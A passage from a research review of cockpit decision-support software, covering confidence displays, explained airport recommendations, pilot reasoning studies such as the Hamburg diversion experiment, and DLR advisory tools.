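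Combining rare cases with common ones can hide overconfidence in the rare ones. Suppose a system gives 1,000 judgments at 80% confidence. Of these, 990 concern routine weather, and 798 are right. The other ten concern damaged aircraft, and only two are right. Overall, 800 of the 1,000 judgments are right, so the system looks perfectly calibrated, but a crew with a damaged aircraft would see "80%" when the real figure is closer to 20%.

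Engineers can generate more cases in simulation, but the resulting confidence is only as reliable as the simulated flights. In the icing project, for example, the neural network performed very well in simulation, which Bragg and colleagues attributed mainly to an accurate model of the forces on the hinges of the control surfaces. They warned that such accuracy might not be available in practice. A second network that didn't use those forces did worse, though large errors were still very rare in simulation.

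They also describe a natural source of confusion, long waves of rising and sinking air in the atmosphere. An aircraft in the sinking part of a wave 8 to 24 kilometres long can lose performance much as it would with ice. If the training flights contain no such waves, the network may report ice with high confidence. Neural networks often give high confidence figures for situations unlike anything in their training data, so a crew can't count on the figure falling in unfamiliar conditions.

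Nor would the figure fall because of a factor that the software doesn't represent at all, such as the traffic at Hanover.

### Would a pilot read the number correctly?

Even an accurate number doesn't help pilots who misread it. Parmar and Thomas (2020) studied this with an outcome probability in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*. They showed 324 students radar images of storms and asked whether a route was safe. Three of the four groups also saw the chance that the route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes, and its accuracy differed between those groups. The students also rated their confidence in their answers.

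Without the probability, the students' confidence ratings had a Brier score of 0.24, about as bad as guessing. With the most accurate version of the tool, their score improved to 0.14, still worse than the tool's own score of 0.04. The students had 20 practice trials with immediate feedback, which pilots can get in a simulator but hardly ever in real emergencies.

The evidence Parmar and Thomas review on pilots is less encouraging. In one earlier study, pilots had maps showing how likely other pilots were to avoid a patch of weather, but they underestimated the risk and flew into those areas. Changing the wording may not solve the problem. In work on wind forecasts by Susan Joslyn and colleagues, people made more errors with "9 out of 10" than with "90%". None of these studies measured the effect of stress in a real emergency, which could make misreading more likely.

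A confidence display also gives the pilot one more item to monitor. Tatasciore and colleagues found no increase in workload or decision time, but their participants were students at a desk with no other task. Bragg and colleagues consider pilots' visual attention already heavily loaded. One way to reduce the burden is to show confidence only when it matters. *Effects of reliability indicators on usage, acceptance and preference* cites work by Okamura and Yamada suggesting that cues may be more effective when they appear in response to a user trusting the system too much or too little than when they are always present. A cockpit version would have to detect when the pilot's trust is misplaced in this way, which is difficult.

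A confidence display is easiest to justify when the software makes the same kind of judgment often enough for engineers to check its calibration, and the pilot has other evidence to use when confidence is low. Icing on approach could meet these conditions if tests in real flights confirm the simulated results. Choosing an airport for a damaged aircraft doesn't meet the first condition. In that case, a statement such as "weather report 50 minutes old" may be safer than a percentage. It covers only one source of doubt, but the pilot can judge it and act on it.

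No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a display of uncertainty or system confidence on pilots. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation*, from September 2026, suggests that showing a recommendation, its rationale, the system's confidence and the next action may be more useful in combat than an exhaustive explanation. This is a design proposal and doesn't show that pilots would make better decisions.

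The closest recent test comes from hospitals. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), users were less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty (p = 0.011). Adding the forecast's past performance didn't restore their confidence. But confidence wasn't significantly related to task performance, so the drop doesn't show that the display made their decisions worse.

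## Is it better to support the pilot's own reasoning than to explain a recommendation?

Software can also help pilots with the work that comes before the decision, and recommend an airport late or not at all. Zhang and colleagues compared this approach with explained recommendations in the study that includes the Hamburg scenario. Six of the eight pilots who saw recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, although coloured highlights explained how the software rated each airport. With a plain table of facts, one of eight did so. With software that supported pilots' reasoning without recommending anything, the number was in between. The experiment is therefore better evidence for showing pilots the facts than for supporting their reasoning.

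### Reasoning forward and backward

A pilot who reasons *forward* starts with the facts, the F in FOR-DEC, and works towards a decision. When Hamburg closes, this pilot may well think of the other diverting flights before choosing an airport. A pilot who reasons *backward* starts at the D, with the recommendation "Hanover", and looks for something wrong with it. The fuel is sufficient, the runway is long enough and the weather is good, so the pilot stops checking.

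Both pilots may read the same figures, but for different purposes. The second pilot mostly checks what is on the screen and stops after finding no reason there to reject Hanover. An explanation could even narrow this check, because it gives the pilot a list of things to look at, and the missing factor isn't on it.

Zhang and colleagues summarise several critics who consider recommendations the wrong starting point. Sean Koon argues that condensing a complex decision into one recommendation inevitably leaves out much of it. Tim Miller argues that recommendations take control away from people and don't fit the way they make decisions. He instead proposes software that helps people evaluate several hypotheses. Danding Wang and colleagues warn that backward reasoning is prone to error.

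Reasoning backward from a recommendation isn't always worse, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one. A pilot who wants to know whether the aircraft can stop at Hanover needs one figure, while finding the best airport means comparing dozens. But checking fails when the pilot doesn't think to check the fact that matters. If the critics are right, recommendations should do the most harm when the software lacks a decisive fact, and little harm otherwise.

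One remedy is to show users the recommendation only after they have made their own decision. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*. According to Zhang and colleagues, such measures reduce overreliance, but users dislike them and get no help while deciding.

### A display that is useful before anything goes wrong

*Continuous support* is meant to provide that help. The software evaluates the surrounding airports throughout the flight and points out possible problems, but it never recommends an airport. This suits pilots, who keep a backup plan in mind even when nothing is wrong.

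Storath, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Building Trust by Supporting Situation Awareness*, showed professional pilots two mock-ups of a diversion tool. One ranked airports by criteria the pilot had entered. The other marked noteworthy values with icons, and clicking an icon brought up a short explanation, for example that heavy traffic at Frankfurt could mean a longer wait. Pilots seemed to prefer the icons. They were also unwilling to work out during an emergency how far to trust a system, and wanted a guarantee that it was trustworthy. Storath and colleagues describe these findings as preliminary.

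For the 2024 study, the researchers put a more developed version on a tablet next to an Airbus A320 simulator. All pilots had a map and a table of nearby airports, with runway data, weather, flying time and the fuel remaining on arrival. The four versions differed as follows:

| Version | Before the emergency | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | Table of facts |
| Recommendations | Nothing | Table sorted by the software's score, with highlights and up to three recommended airports |
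| Continuous support | Table with highlights | Table sorted by flying time, with highlights adjusted to the emergency |
| Combination | Table with highlights | Same as the recommendations version |

A yellow highlight meant that an airport barely met a criterion, and a red one meant that it failed the criterion. The highlights served as the explanation in the versions with recommendations, while in continuous support they were hints about what deserved attention. For instance, the software might not highlight a crosswind of 16 knots in normal flight but might do so after an engine failure.

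The recommendations came from the weighted score described earlier, which the researchers had tuned by hand. They argue that because the score used so many criteria, a pilot would find it about as hard to see why an airport ranked first as if a neural network had done the ranking. Pilots could at least see and change every criterion in the table.

Every version that recommended an airport also showed highlights, so we can't tell from the study what the explanation itself contributed. The study compares an explained recommendation with other kinds of help, which is the comparison an airline would make when choosing between such tools.

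Eight pilots used each version, and all went through three scenarios in the same order while thinking aloud. Thirty of the 32 pilots were first officers and two were captains. Each worked alone, without a second pilot who might have raised the traffic at Hanover. The researchers encouraged them to consider whatever they would in a real flight, and told them that the software used only the information in the table.

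### Three emergencies

In the first scenario, an engine failed shortly after the aircraft left Geneva for London. The software recommended Paris Charles de Gaulle, a large airport with excellent facilities. The researchers intended this to be good advice so that pilots would start out trusting the tool. Thirty of the 32 pilots chose Charles de Gaulle.

In the second, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea on the way from Tenerife to Munich, and the software recommends Casablanca. The four pilots consulted beforehand had preferred Faro in Portugal or a return to Tenerife, so the researchers expected pilots to resist the recommendation. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who saw only the table of facts. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

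The recommendation made little difference to the choice in either scenario, because almost all the pilots without one chose the same airport. The Hamburg scenario divided them:

| Number of pilots (out of 8) | Baseline | Recommendations | Continuous support | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose Berlin | 7 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Chose another airport | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
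| Gave traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |

If a pilot mentioned the traffic, the researchers replied that Hanover was running out of capacity. The first row therefore counts pilots who never mentioned the traffic.

Only the recommendations group differed significantly from the baseline (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). Its pilots were six times as likely as those in the baseline group to overlook the traffic, but because the groups were so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.92 to 39 times. The increases with continuous support (p = 0.14) and the combination (p = 0.28) could easily be chance. Six pilots overlooked the traffic with recommendations and three with the combination, but the researchers didn't test this difference, and it could also be chance.

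The table of facts looks less protective in the last row. Two baseline pilots avoided Hanover because Berlin was closer and didn't mention traffic, so they made a good choice without noticing the problem. Counting only pilots who gave traffic as a reason, the baseline and the combination each have five of eight, while continuous support has three and recommendations have two. On this measure, hints alone were hardly better than recommendations.

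Three pilots in the recommendations group ignored the suggested airports and worked out their own options. Two of them were the only pilots in the group who thought of the traffic. This fits the critics' argument, but those two may have been more independent thinkers who would have thought of it with any display.

### A red highlight can work like a recommendation

The software's effect on the choice was clearest with Berlin. Berlin was the baseline group's favourite, but the software left it out of its three recommendations because the weather there was slightly worse. Nobody in the recommendations group chose Berlin, although it was in the table and the airline was happy with it.

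The highlights also made Berlin look worse. Its runway was slightly wet, which the table listed as a braking action of "medium to good", and the software coloured this red. Pilots with the plain table dismissed the wet runway in a few words or didn't mention it. Many pilots with highlights also considered it harmless, but found the colour hard to ignore. One pilot in the continuous support group said red "doesn't look so good" to her, and that this was why she had looked at Hanover.

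The software influenced her even though she had no recommendation to reason backward from, so removing recommendations doesn't remove that influence. The highlight was a faithful explanation, because Berlin had failed the criterion. But the criterion was stricter than the pilots' own judgment, and the colour gave it more weight than the words "medium to good" did. Pilots could have raised the same objection to the recommendation, since editing the criteria would have changed the ranking. A more sensible limit might have prevented the problem in both versions.

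### Faster decisions, but not because of recommendations alone

After the engine failure, pilots decided faster on average with each of the three versions that had software support than with the table of facts. The difference was 85 seconds with recommendations (p = 0.066), 99 seconds with continuous support (p = 0.025) and 119 seconds with the combination (p = 0.006). The difference for the combination could plausibly be as small as 30 seconds or as large as three and a half minutes.

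In the medical emergency, pilots with the combination were 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone (p = 0.073). When Hamburg closed, decision times didn't differ noticeably (p = 0.66). Zhang and colleagues call some differences significant at p < 0.1. At the usual threshold of 0.05, only the time savings from continuous support and the combination after the engine failure are significant.

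The urgency of each scenario may explain the pattern. After the engine failure, pilots compared several airports in some detail, and the software made this quicker. When a passenger was dying, they checked that nothing was wrong with the nearest airport and went there, and a plain table was enough for that. When Hamburg was closed and there was no immediate danger, they took their time whatever was on the screen.

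Recommendations alone were no faster than hints alone, because pilots had to check the recommended airport. In the medical emergency, six of the eight pilots with the combination used the recommendation to confirm a choice they already had in mind, compared with two of the eight who had recommendations alone. Some had decided on a suitable airport for an urgent case while the flight was still normal. (The counts come from what pilots said aloud, so others may have done the same silently.)

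Timing started when a pilot opened the tool or switched it to emergency mode, so it left out the time that pilots with continuous support had already spent on the table. That is fair to the extent that pilots have time to spare in cruise. But the participants knew they were in a study of diversions, and the emergency came within minutes. A pilot who diverts once or twice in thousands of hours may stop looking at the table long before needing it.

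The preparation was also of little use when something unexpected happened. While pilots spent several minutes securing the failed engine, the aircraft moved so far that they had to get their bearings again. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an emergency that would require a quick landing, but they ended up needing an airport near Hamburg and had plenty of time to reach it.

### What the pilots valued and what they asked

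In the interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots named the quick overview of a lot of information as the tool's greatest benefit. The baseline version also provided this overview. Several pilots said that crews at some airlines fill in a similar table by hand as part of the FOR-DEC routine. One said that a crew can spend hours on the routine but only has fuel for half an hour.

Six pilots found it overwhelming to see all the information in the overview at once, and 14 said the highlights helped them find an airport's limitations quickly. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All the pilots accepted hints and highlights in principle, but seven stressed that a highlight has to make sense.

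Seventeen pilots asked exactly what the software had taken into account, such as whether the flying time included the approach, whether the fuel on arrival included the final reserve, and whether the stopping margin allowed for the failed engine. Far fewer asked how the software worked. Three asked why it recommended a particular airport, four asked how it weighted the criteria, and four asked why it highlighted a value.

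The comparison is somewhat uneven, because half the pilots never saw a recommendation and had no reason to ask about one. Even so, a precise column heading such as "fuel on arrival, after final reserve" would answer more of these questions than an explanation of the scoring. It would also affect safety, because a pilot who wrongly assumes the reserve is still in the tank could choose an airport that is too far away.

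When the software didn't recommend their favourite airport, some pilots relaxed or removed criteria they considered unimportant. Those who then got the recommendation they wanted took it as confirmation. This is weak support for a decision, because they had changed the criteria until the software recommended their favourite. One pilot reconsidered his choice because he couldn't get the software to recommend it, which seems the more valuable result.

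### Computer suggestions in flight planning

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how an early suggestion affects pilots' planning. They asked 30 airline pilots to find new routes around storms in four cases, with ten pilots using each of three planning systems.

With the simplest system, pilots sketched a route on a map one leg at a time, and the computer calculated the fuel and arrival time. The second system could also, on request, find the shortest route within the pilot's limits for turbulence and rain. The third had the same tools but showed a suggested route automatically as soon as there was a problem.

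In the first case, a line of thunderstorms lay across a flight from Portland to Northbrook in Illinois. All 30 pilots went north of it, but they chose different routes:

| Pilots (out of 10) | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Worked out more than one specific route | 6 | 1 | 1 |

Six of the pilots who sketched their routes stayed farther from the storm. Layton and colleagues consider all these routes reasonable, but how pilots arrived at them matters. To draw the next leg, the pilots who sketched had to zoom in on the point where they could turn south. There they saw how close the shorter route came to the storm, and several wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at the finished route on the national map and concluded it was fine.

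The paper calls overreliance a "shallow" label for this behaviour. The software had done the step in which pilots would have noticed the uncertainty, so they could have missed it without trusting the computer too much. An explanation of the route wouldn't necessarily bring that step back, because pilots could read it without looking closely at the critical turn.

The suggestion had the same effect when pilots asked for it as when it appeared automatically. One pilot looked at the weather, decided to go north, and only then asked the computer, which suggested a route that looked like what he had in mind. He had worked out the general direction himself but left the details of the route to the computer, and the risk was in those details. So forming an opinion before seeing the recommendation may not be enough.

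The second case shows the benefit of a suggestion. On a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, pilots could pass a storm to the north or the south. The southern side looked easier on the weather map but had headwinds. Four of the ten pilots who only sketched went south, compared with one of those who could request a suggestion and none of those who received one automatically. The southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel. Three of the pilots who sketched hadn't looked at the winds.

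For the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose a situation where the computer's suggestion was poor. The program treated the weather forecast as certain and proposed a route between two severe storms that could grow together. Pilots with automatic suggestions also learned that the program chose this route because it avoided all forecast turbulence and rain. That explanation was accurate but omitted the most important fact, that summer storms in Texas are notoriously unpredictable.

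*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, covers the same experiment and reports that one of the designs caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor change to the flight plan. The figure presumably refers to the Texas case. With groups of ten, it could mean four pilots against one or eight against two, so it is less precise than it sounds.

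### Showing the limits instead of a route

*Ecological interface design* is another way to support forward reasoning. The display shows which actions physics and the rules allow, and the pilot chooses among them. For example, a map can shade every safe turning point instead of drawing one route.

Friesen, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight*, tested such a *constraint-based* display in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. Eight helicopter pilots, five with private licences and three with commercial or higher ones, had to fly around bad weather with limited fuel. Each used three displays:

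- a map of the weather and the targets
- an *advisory* display, which added the shortest safe route that the software could find
- a constraint-based display, which added all the safe turning points and the extra distance each would cost

The constraint-based display showed the extra distance as ellipses. If *a* is the distance from the helicopter to the turning point, *b* the distance from there to the target, and *d* the direct distance, the detour costs:

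extra distance = a + b − d

All points with the same total *a* + *b* lie on an ellipse around the helicopter and the target. A pilot could therefore see that turning anywhere on the first ellipse would add one kilometre, and turning anywhere on the second would add two.

The software evaluated only routes with a single turn, and the researchers tested pilots in two situations it couldn't handle. In one, the best route had two turns and went between two areas of bad weather. In the other, new bad weather appeared on the map but wasn't included in the software's calculations, and it made the route around the other side shorter.

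| Pilots (out of 8) who chose the best route | Map only | Advisory | Constraint-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in the weather | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| New bad weather | 6 | 4 | 7 |

The displays differed significantly for the gap (p < 0.01). The differences for the new weather did not meet the stricter significance threshold that the researchers used because they ran several tests.

The suggested route ran straight through the new bad weather, so pilots could see it was wrong. None of them followed it exactly, but half still went around the weather on the side the software had suggested. A recommendation can evidently influence pilots even after they reject it. Better information about the software's reliability might not have helped, because these pilots already knew the advice was wrong.

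The constraint-based display had the same omissions, since its shaded area did not account for the gap or the new weather. But it gave pilots a range of possibilities to consider instead of one answer to accept. The icing experiments suggest something similar, since wrong information did less harm when displayed as a status than as a command.

However, pilots did no better overall with the constraint-based display than with the plain map. With each display, 14 of 16 decisions were good. Pilots also found the ellipses hard to learn, and one said that "you must calculate and do too much." As in the Hamburg scenario, leaving out a suggested answer helped, but the extra support made no measurable difference.

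Pilots nevertheless preferred the advisory display, even when its route led through bad weather. Friesen and colleagues suggest that pilots may have rated its convenience or not noticed a better route. The display gave no reasons for its suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would have prevented the errors.

### The case for recommending anyway

These experiments focus on situations where the software is missing something, which puts recommendations at a disadvantage. In the first two scenarios of the diversion study, pilots chose the same airport without recommendations, so the recommendations could do little good. In the third, they did harm. The study had no scenario in which most unaided pilots would have chosen badly and the software would have recommended a better airport.

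Such situations do occur. The pilots flying to Joliet overlooked the headwinds and, much more seriously, the crews at Colorado Springs chose the long, windswept runway. Both groups had access to the relevant facts. Four of the pilots interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that software can draw attention to a good but unfamiliar airport and doesn't overlook things when time is short. For instance, pilots who knew North Africa said that many colleagues were unduly reluctant to land there.

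Even the helicopter display was useful as long as its assumptions held. On the course without new bad weather, pilots with a suggested route never overestimated their ability to complete the course with the fuel they had. Pilots did so in four of 14 predictions with the plain map and five of 14 with the constraint-based display.

The better approach therefore depends on whether the pilot or the software is more likely to miss something important. Software is good at comparing fuel and wind across twenty airports, while pilots are good at foreseeing how a power cut at Hamburg will affect Hanover. But nobody knows during the flight which kind of problem it is.

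Zhang and colleagues conclude that recommendations should come towards the end of the pilot's reasoning, to confirm or challenge a choice the pilot has already made. They call this *process-oriented support*. One captain compared it to working with a first officer. If he names his preferred airport first and asks for an opinion, the first officer will agree, so he asks for the first officer's view before giving his own.

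Several pilots suggested that the tool show its recommendation only after the pilot had reached a decision. This would keep the two judgments separate and, unlike ordinary cognitive forcing, give the pilot a table of facts to use while deciding. A crew with a fire on board would need a way to skip the wait. The combination in the experiment was less strict and showed the recommendations as soon as pilots switched to emergency mode. In the Hamburg scenario, six of the eight pilots who used it considered the first few airports on the software's list, and three went to Hanover without considering the traffic.

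## What do pilots want explained, and how much can they use under time pressure?

When asked what a cockpit adviser should explain, pilots mostly want to know which facts it used, how recent those facts are and what the other options look like. How much of this they can use depends on the time available, which ranges from seconds before a collision to half an hour or more in a diversion with fuel to spare. The studies in which pilots shaped or judged such displays are small, and nearly all recorded only opinions. One counted crashes, but it compared two kinds of assistant rather than two kinds of explanation.

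According to African Pilot (2026), pilots' organisations similarly want software to present options instead of directives, and they want pilots to understand how it produces those options, how reliable they are and when they may fail. A crew could use all of this information when choosing an airport, but none of it when about to hit another aircraft.

### A few seconds: obey now, understand later

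The collision avoidance system usually first announces "Traffic, traffic" so that the crew looks for the other aircraft. If the two aircraft keep getting closer, it gives a command such as "Climb, climb", typically 15 to 35 seconds before they would be closest. The pilot should start to respond within about five seconds. Reading a twelve-word reason at four words a second would take three of those five seconds.

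The most important reason for obeying a collision avoidance command is the same in every encounter, so pilots can learn it in training. When both aircraft carry the system, the two units coordinate their commands so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot who does the opposite of the command may therefore steer into the other aircraft. This happened over Überlingen in southern Germany in July 2002, when one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite the system's command to climb. The other crew obeyed its command to descend, and the aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

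Pilots can't learn from training why the system commanded a particular aircraft to climb. That explanation has to come afterwards, when the crew reports the event and the airline replays the recorded flight data. It comes too late to help during the encounter, but it lets pilots see whether the command was sound, which affects how readily they obey the next one.

This arrangement suits a narrow task. The commands cover little more than climbing or descending, and engineers can test them on huge numbers of simulated encounters. In a diversion, however, the decisive reason may be a crosswind, a hospital or the traffic at Hanover, and training cannot tell a crew in advance which it will be.

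### Short alerts during take-off

Pilots have a little more time during a take-off, but not enough for a conversation. *A Pilot Study*, by Arnold, Robertson and colleagues, compared short, unprompted alerts with a chat assistant that waited for questions. Most of the 23 volunteers were not airline pilots. The volunteers flew a small propeller aircraft at its maximum weight in a desktop simulator, taking off from Telluride, a mountain airport in Colorado, on a very hot day. The two scenarios were based on real accidents.

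In one scenario, the engine lost part of its power at the start of the take-off run. The only clue was an engine speed of 2,500 revolutions per minute instead of at least 2,650, and the only correct response was to stop. In the other, the engine worked, but pilots had to pick the safer runway, set the flaps correctly and resist pulling the nose up when the climb was slow.

| Outcome | Chat assistant | Short alerts |
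|---|---|---|
| Stopped the take-off with a weak engine | 0% | 80% |
| Climbed safely over the mountains | 36% | 100% |

The alerts, given both as text and aloud, warned about airspeed problems and the runway, and reminded pilots of the flaps and landing gear. The chat assistant was a 2024 language model with access to the aircraft's manuals. Pilots could type or speak to it, but a pilot who hasn't noticed that the engine is weak has no reason to ask about it. Arnold and colleagues attribute two crashes directly to the chat assistant and warn that language models can make false statements.

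The difference in outcomes is very large for such a small study, but its cause is unclear. The alerting software read the aircraft's instruments, while the chat assistant started with only a description of the aircraft and its route. The alerting software also drew on past accident reports, and the researchers had built the scenarios from past accidents. The experiment supports telling pilots about a hazard without waiting for them to ask. It doesn't show whether including reasons made the alerts more effective, because no group received the same alerts without reasons.

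A prototype from Stanford University (2026) also relies on requests from the pilot. It runs on an iPad. When a pilot asks about something like a warning light, it searches checklists and manuals and returns guidance within seconds. Its developer tested it in a simulator and took it into the cockpit of a Learjet 25. Fast retrieval would reduce the time spent finding the right page, but the crew would still need time to check that the page fits the problem.

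### When the software works through the checklist itself

An engine problem in cruise usually leaves the pilot minutes to respond, but software can take that time away by acting too soon. Saunders, Blundell and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for 'intelligent assistant' systems in future flight deck design*, built an assistant for a pilot whose colleague has become incapacitated. When the oil in one engine got too hot, the assistant carried out parts of the shutdown checklist on its own. It showed finished items in green, waiting items in amber and the current item in white, with a countdown that gave the pilot five to ten seconds to step in.

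Four pilots tried the assistant in a simulator at Cranfield University: two military pilots, a commercial and test pilot, and a private pilot. Two flew six scenarios and two flew eight. The scenarios varied how the assistant communicated (on the screen, by voice, by moving the throttle levers, or with a combination of these) and whether the pilot was in the seat when the trouble began. After each scenario, a researcher interviewed the pilot for about 20 minutes. The study did not measure errors or how well pilots understood the situation.

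All four pilots found the countdowns too short, though they had estimated those times themselves in earlier workshops. This shows how poorly people can predict what they will be able to follow. But longer countdowns might not have helped. One pilot said "you're drawn to monitoring that to the expense of almost everything else." Another said that while he was listening to the voice and watching the checklist, he could easily miss that he hadn't set up the descent.

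An airliner at cruising altitude can't hold its height on one engine, so the pilot needs to increase thrust on the good engine, coordinate a descent with air traffic control and then secure the bad one. The assistant started with the checklist and left out the thrust setting. Even if the display had explained every item perfectly, it would have drawn attention to the checklist when the descent was more urgent.

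Pilots also wanted to be able to refuse an action. In today's cockpits, one pilot touches a critical switch and the other confirms it is the right one before the first pilot moves it. With the assistant, a pilot who disagreed could only turn the whole system off. Several suggested a button to start the automatic actions when they were ready. For critical switches, asking "Shut down engine 1?" may be more useful than explaining why the engine should stop, because the question gives the pilot something specific to check and a way to say no.

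The spoken narration was unpopular because it competed with the radio. Pilots preferred chimes, or speech only for important events, although one liked the voice but wanted to be able to silence it. Another wanted the voice to announce what the assistant was doing instead of reading out the checklist. Saunders and colleagues nevertheless conclude, based only on what pilots said in interviews, that narration improved pilots' overall awareness.

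Even the countdown was ambiguous, because the designers had used the same timer for the assistant's actions and the pilot's. One pilot watched it reach zero, saw that nothing had happened and only then realised "oh, that's for me to do it". Adding the words "you" and "automatic" might have prevented the confusion.

A pilot returning to the cockpit needs a different explanation. The assistant could list its past actions with the time of each, but to judge whether the shutdown was right, the pilot would also need to know the oil temperature at the time. One pilot suggested training crews to check the main flight display for automatic actions as soon as they return.

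### Stating a goal before seeing a route

When bad weather is still far ahead, pilots have enough time to compare routes. Hentati, Letouze and colleagues, in *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation*, let pilots tell the software whether they cared most about passenger comfort, airline profit or "pilot cognitive comfort", roughly how little mental effort the route would demand. The display then showed routes with a score for each goal, and more detail on request.

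When a pilot states a goal, the explanation can refer to it. "This route is smoother but costs more" is a useful reason for a pilot who has just put comfort first. Stating a goal also makes disagreement easier, because the pilot can change the goal instead of disputing a single overall score.

Six airline pilots with an average of 9,045 flight hours talked their way through a mock-up of a flight from Marseille to Munich in four kinds of weather. They tried three forms of assistance:

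- *Three routes*, all chosen to serve the pilot's main goal
- *One route* for minor threats, and three routes otherwise
- *Two routes*, one that spread the losses evenly over the other two goals and one that weighed those losses against the gain on the main goal

The researchers had expected pilots to make better decisions with the forms in which the software took more initiative. The pilots tended to rate the three-route form most useful and the one-route form least useful. However, the two-route form did worst on the usability questionnaire, perhaps partly because its labels, "least negative impact" and "best compromise", sound almost alike. Because the study had six pilots, Hentati and colleagues treat all these differences only as trends.

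The researchers also observed that pilots decided quickly when given one route and took longer with two or three, but did not report times. They suggest that pilots may have accepted the single route because it was offered, even when it wasn't the best for them. Nobody scored the choices, so we can't tell whether the quick decisions were efficient or careless. The pilots also had ample time, so their preference for several options may not hold in an emergency.

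Pilots understood comfort and profit easily but struggled with "pilot cognitive comfort", so a score for that goal explained very little to them. The display also had a grey safety bar, which couldn't help pilots choose between routes because the software only offered routes it rated as safe and the bar was fixed at 100%. When the researchers asked how the display should present further explanations, the pilots said they would need to try several prototypes before forming an opinion.

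### Comparing airports after a failure

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) has built several tools for choosing a diversion airport. In *Evaluation of an Alternate Airport Assistant Prototype*, Paul, González Cabeza and Schmitz showed one of them to 14 pilots by video conference. The pilots couldn't operate the software directly. They were very experienced, and those who answered the background questions averaged 15,600 flight hours.

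Both scenarios involved failures that left time to think. On a flight from Stockholm to Rome on a windy day, the rudder jammed, which meant the aircraft could land only in crosswinds of up to 15 knots. On a flight from Marseille to Stavanger, the aircraft lost the fluid in one hydraulic system. The crew could still extend the landing gear but not retract it, so after a failed landing attempt the aircraft would burn much more fuel and could not go far.

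The tool coloured each runway green or red. Moving the mouse over a red one brought up the reason, such as too much crosswind, too little stopping distance or weather below the minimum for the approach. It also ranked the airports by five equally weighted factors: stopping margin, fuel on arrival, distance, crosswind and forecast storm clouds. The ranking method imagines an ideal airport with the best value on every factor and a worst one with the poorest values, and calculates:

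closeness = distance to worst / (distance to worst + distance to ideal)

"Distance" here means difference in the factor values, not miles. An airport with a score of 1 would match the ideal airport. Equal weights make the formula easy to describe, but they ignore the fact that crosswind is decisive when the rudder is jammed. In that case, telling the pilot why a runway is red is more useful than explaining how the airports were ranked.

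Pilots rated most features favourably, and 11 gave the tool good marks for support in the hydraulic scenario. They found one view less helpful. It compared airports using coloured bars, each scaled to the largest difference in its column. In a hypothetical example, if one airport is 90 miles farther away than the reference and another is 900 miles farther, the first airport's bar is one-tenth of full height. If the pilot could remove the more distant airport and the next largest difference were 180 miles, the first airport's bar would rise to half height. Four pilots said this scaling made the bars harder to interpret, and most said the view was complex and took practice.

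Thirteen of the 14 said that the filter for airports suited to their airline didn't cover what they needed. They suggested adding the availability of maintenance, medical care, ground handling and a second independent runway in case one closed. They were asking for missing information, which an explanation of the existing score would not have provided.

Paul and colleagues recorded ratings and comments but didn't time the pilots or judge their choices, and they note that the results don't apply to time-critical emergencies. DLR (2025) also reports positive feedback from a simulator test of the Virtual Co-Pilot, an app for choosing airports. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, describes another tool for the same task, meant to save pilots from checking many sources by hand.

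### How the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System took shape

DLR's longest series of design studies concerns the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System, the cockpit adviser for which researchers compared rule learners and a neural network. In *Intelligent Pilot Advisory System*, Würfel, Djartov and colleagues began with interviews and videos of simulated emergencies. Crews wanted help gathering information, analysing the situation and generating options, especially when they suddenly needed another airport.

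*User-Centered Design of an Intelligent Pilot Advisory System for Non-Emergency Scenarios* (Ternus, 2024) gives more detail on those interviews with seven active airline pilots. The pilots wanted to know which criteria the software used and how old its data were. They also wanted better forecasts of weather and traffic along the route, and a system that would tell them how a technical fault would affect the flight. Some worried that understanding the software's results would take too much effort.

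In *Operationalizing AI explainability using interpretability cues in the cockpit*, Würfel, Papenfuß and Wies (2024) drew four requirements for "interpretability cues" from a study with airline pilots. The pilots thought aloud while using a simple clickable mock-up that contained no working AI, so the researchers supplied the results themselves. Interpretability cues are pieces of information from the software's calculation that let pilots work out the reasons with their own knowledge. A pilot who sees "crosswind 28 knots" beside a poor rating hardly needs a sentence to connect them.

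This approach saves reading time, but it depends on the pilot correctly inferring the reason for the software's rating. If a short runway caused the low rating and the pilot attributed it to something else, the pilot would have a convincing but false explanation.

*Human System Exploration for the AI-based flight deck decision support system IPAS* (Würfel and Flemisch, 2024) reports a test of a working version. Seven airline pilots used it in five emergencies in an Airbus A321 simulator, then filled in questionnaires and gave interviews. They agreed that it helped them choose a suitable airport by offering more options and pointing out additional factors. The researchers did not measure whether the pilots chose better airports than they would have alone, and planned a later comparison with and without the system.

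The pilots asked for wording closer to their own, different colours for the ratings, and a map they could hide. They also wanted to see how much fuel and what "plan B" they would have left when they reached the chosen airport. Knowing the fallback option helps a crew judge how serious the consequences would be if the software were wrong, whereas an explanation of a rating covers only the present decision.

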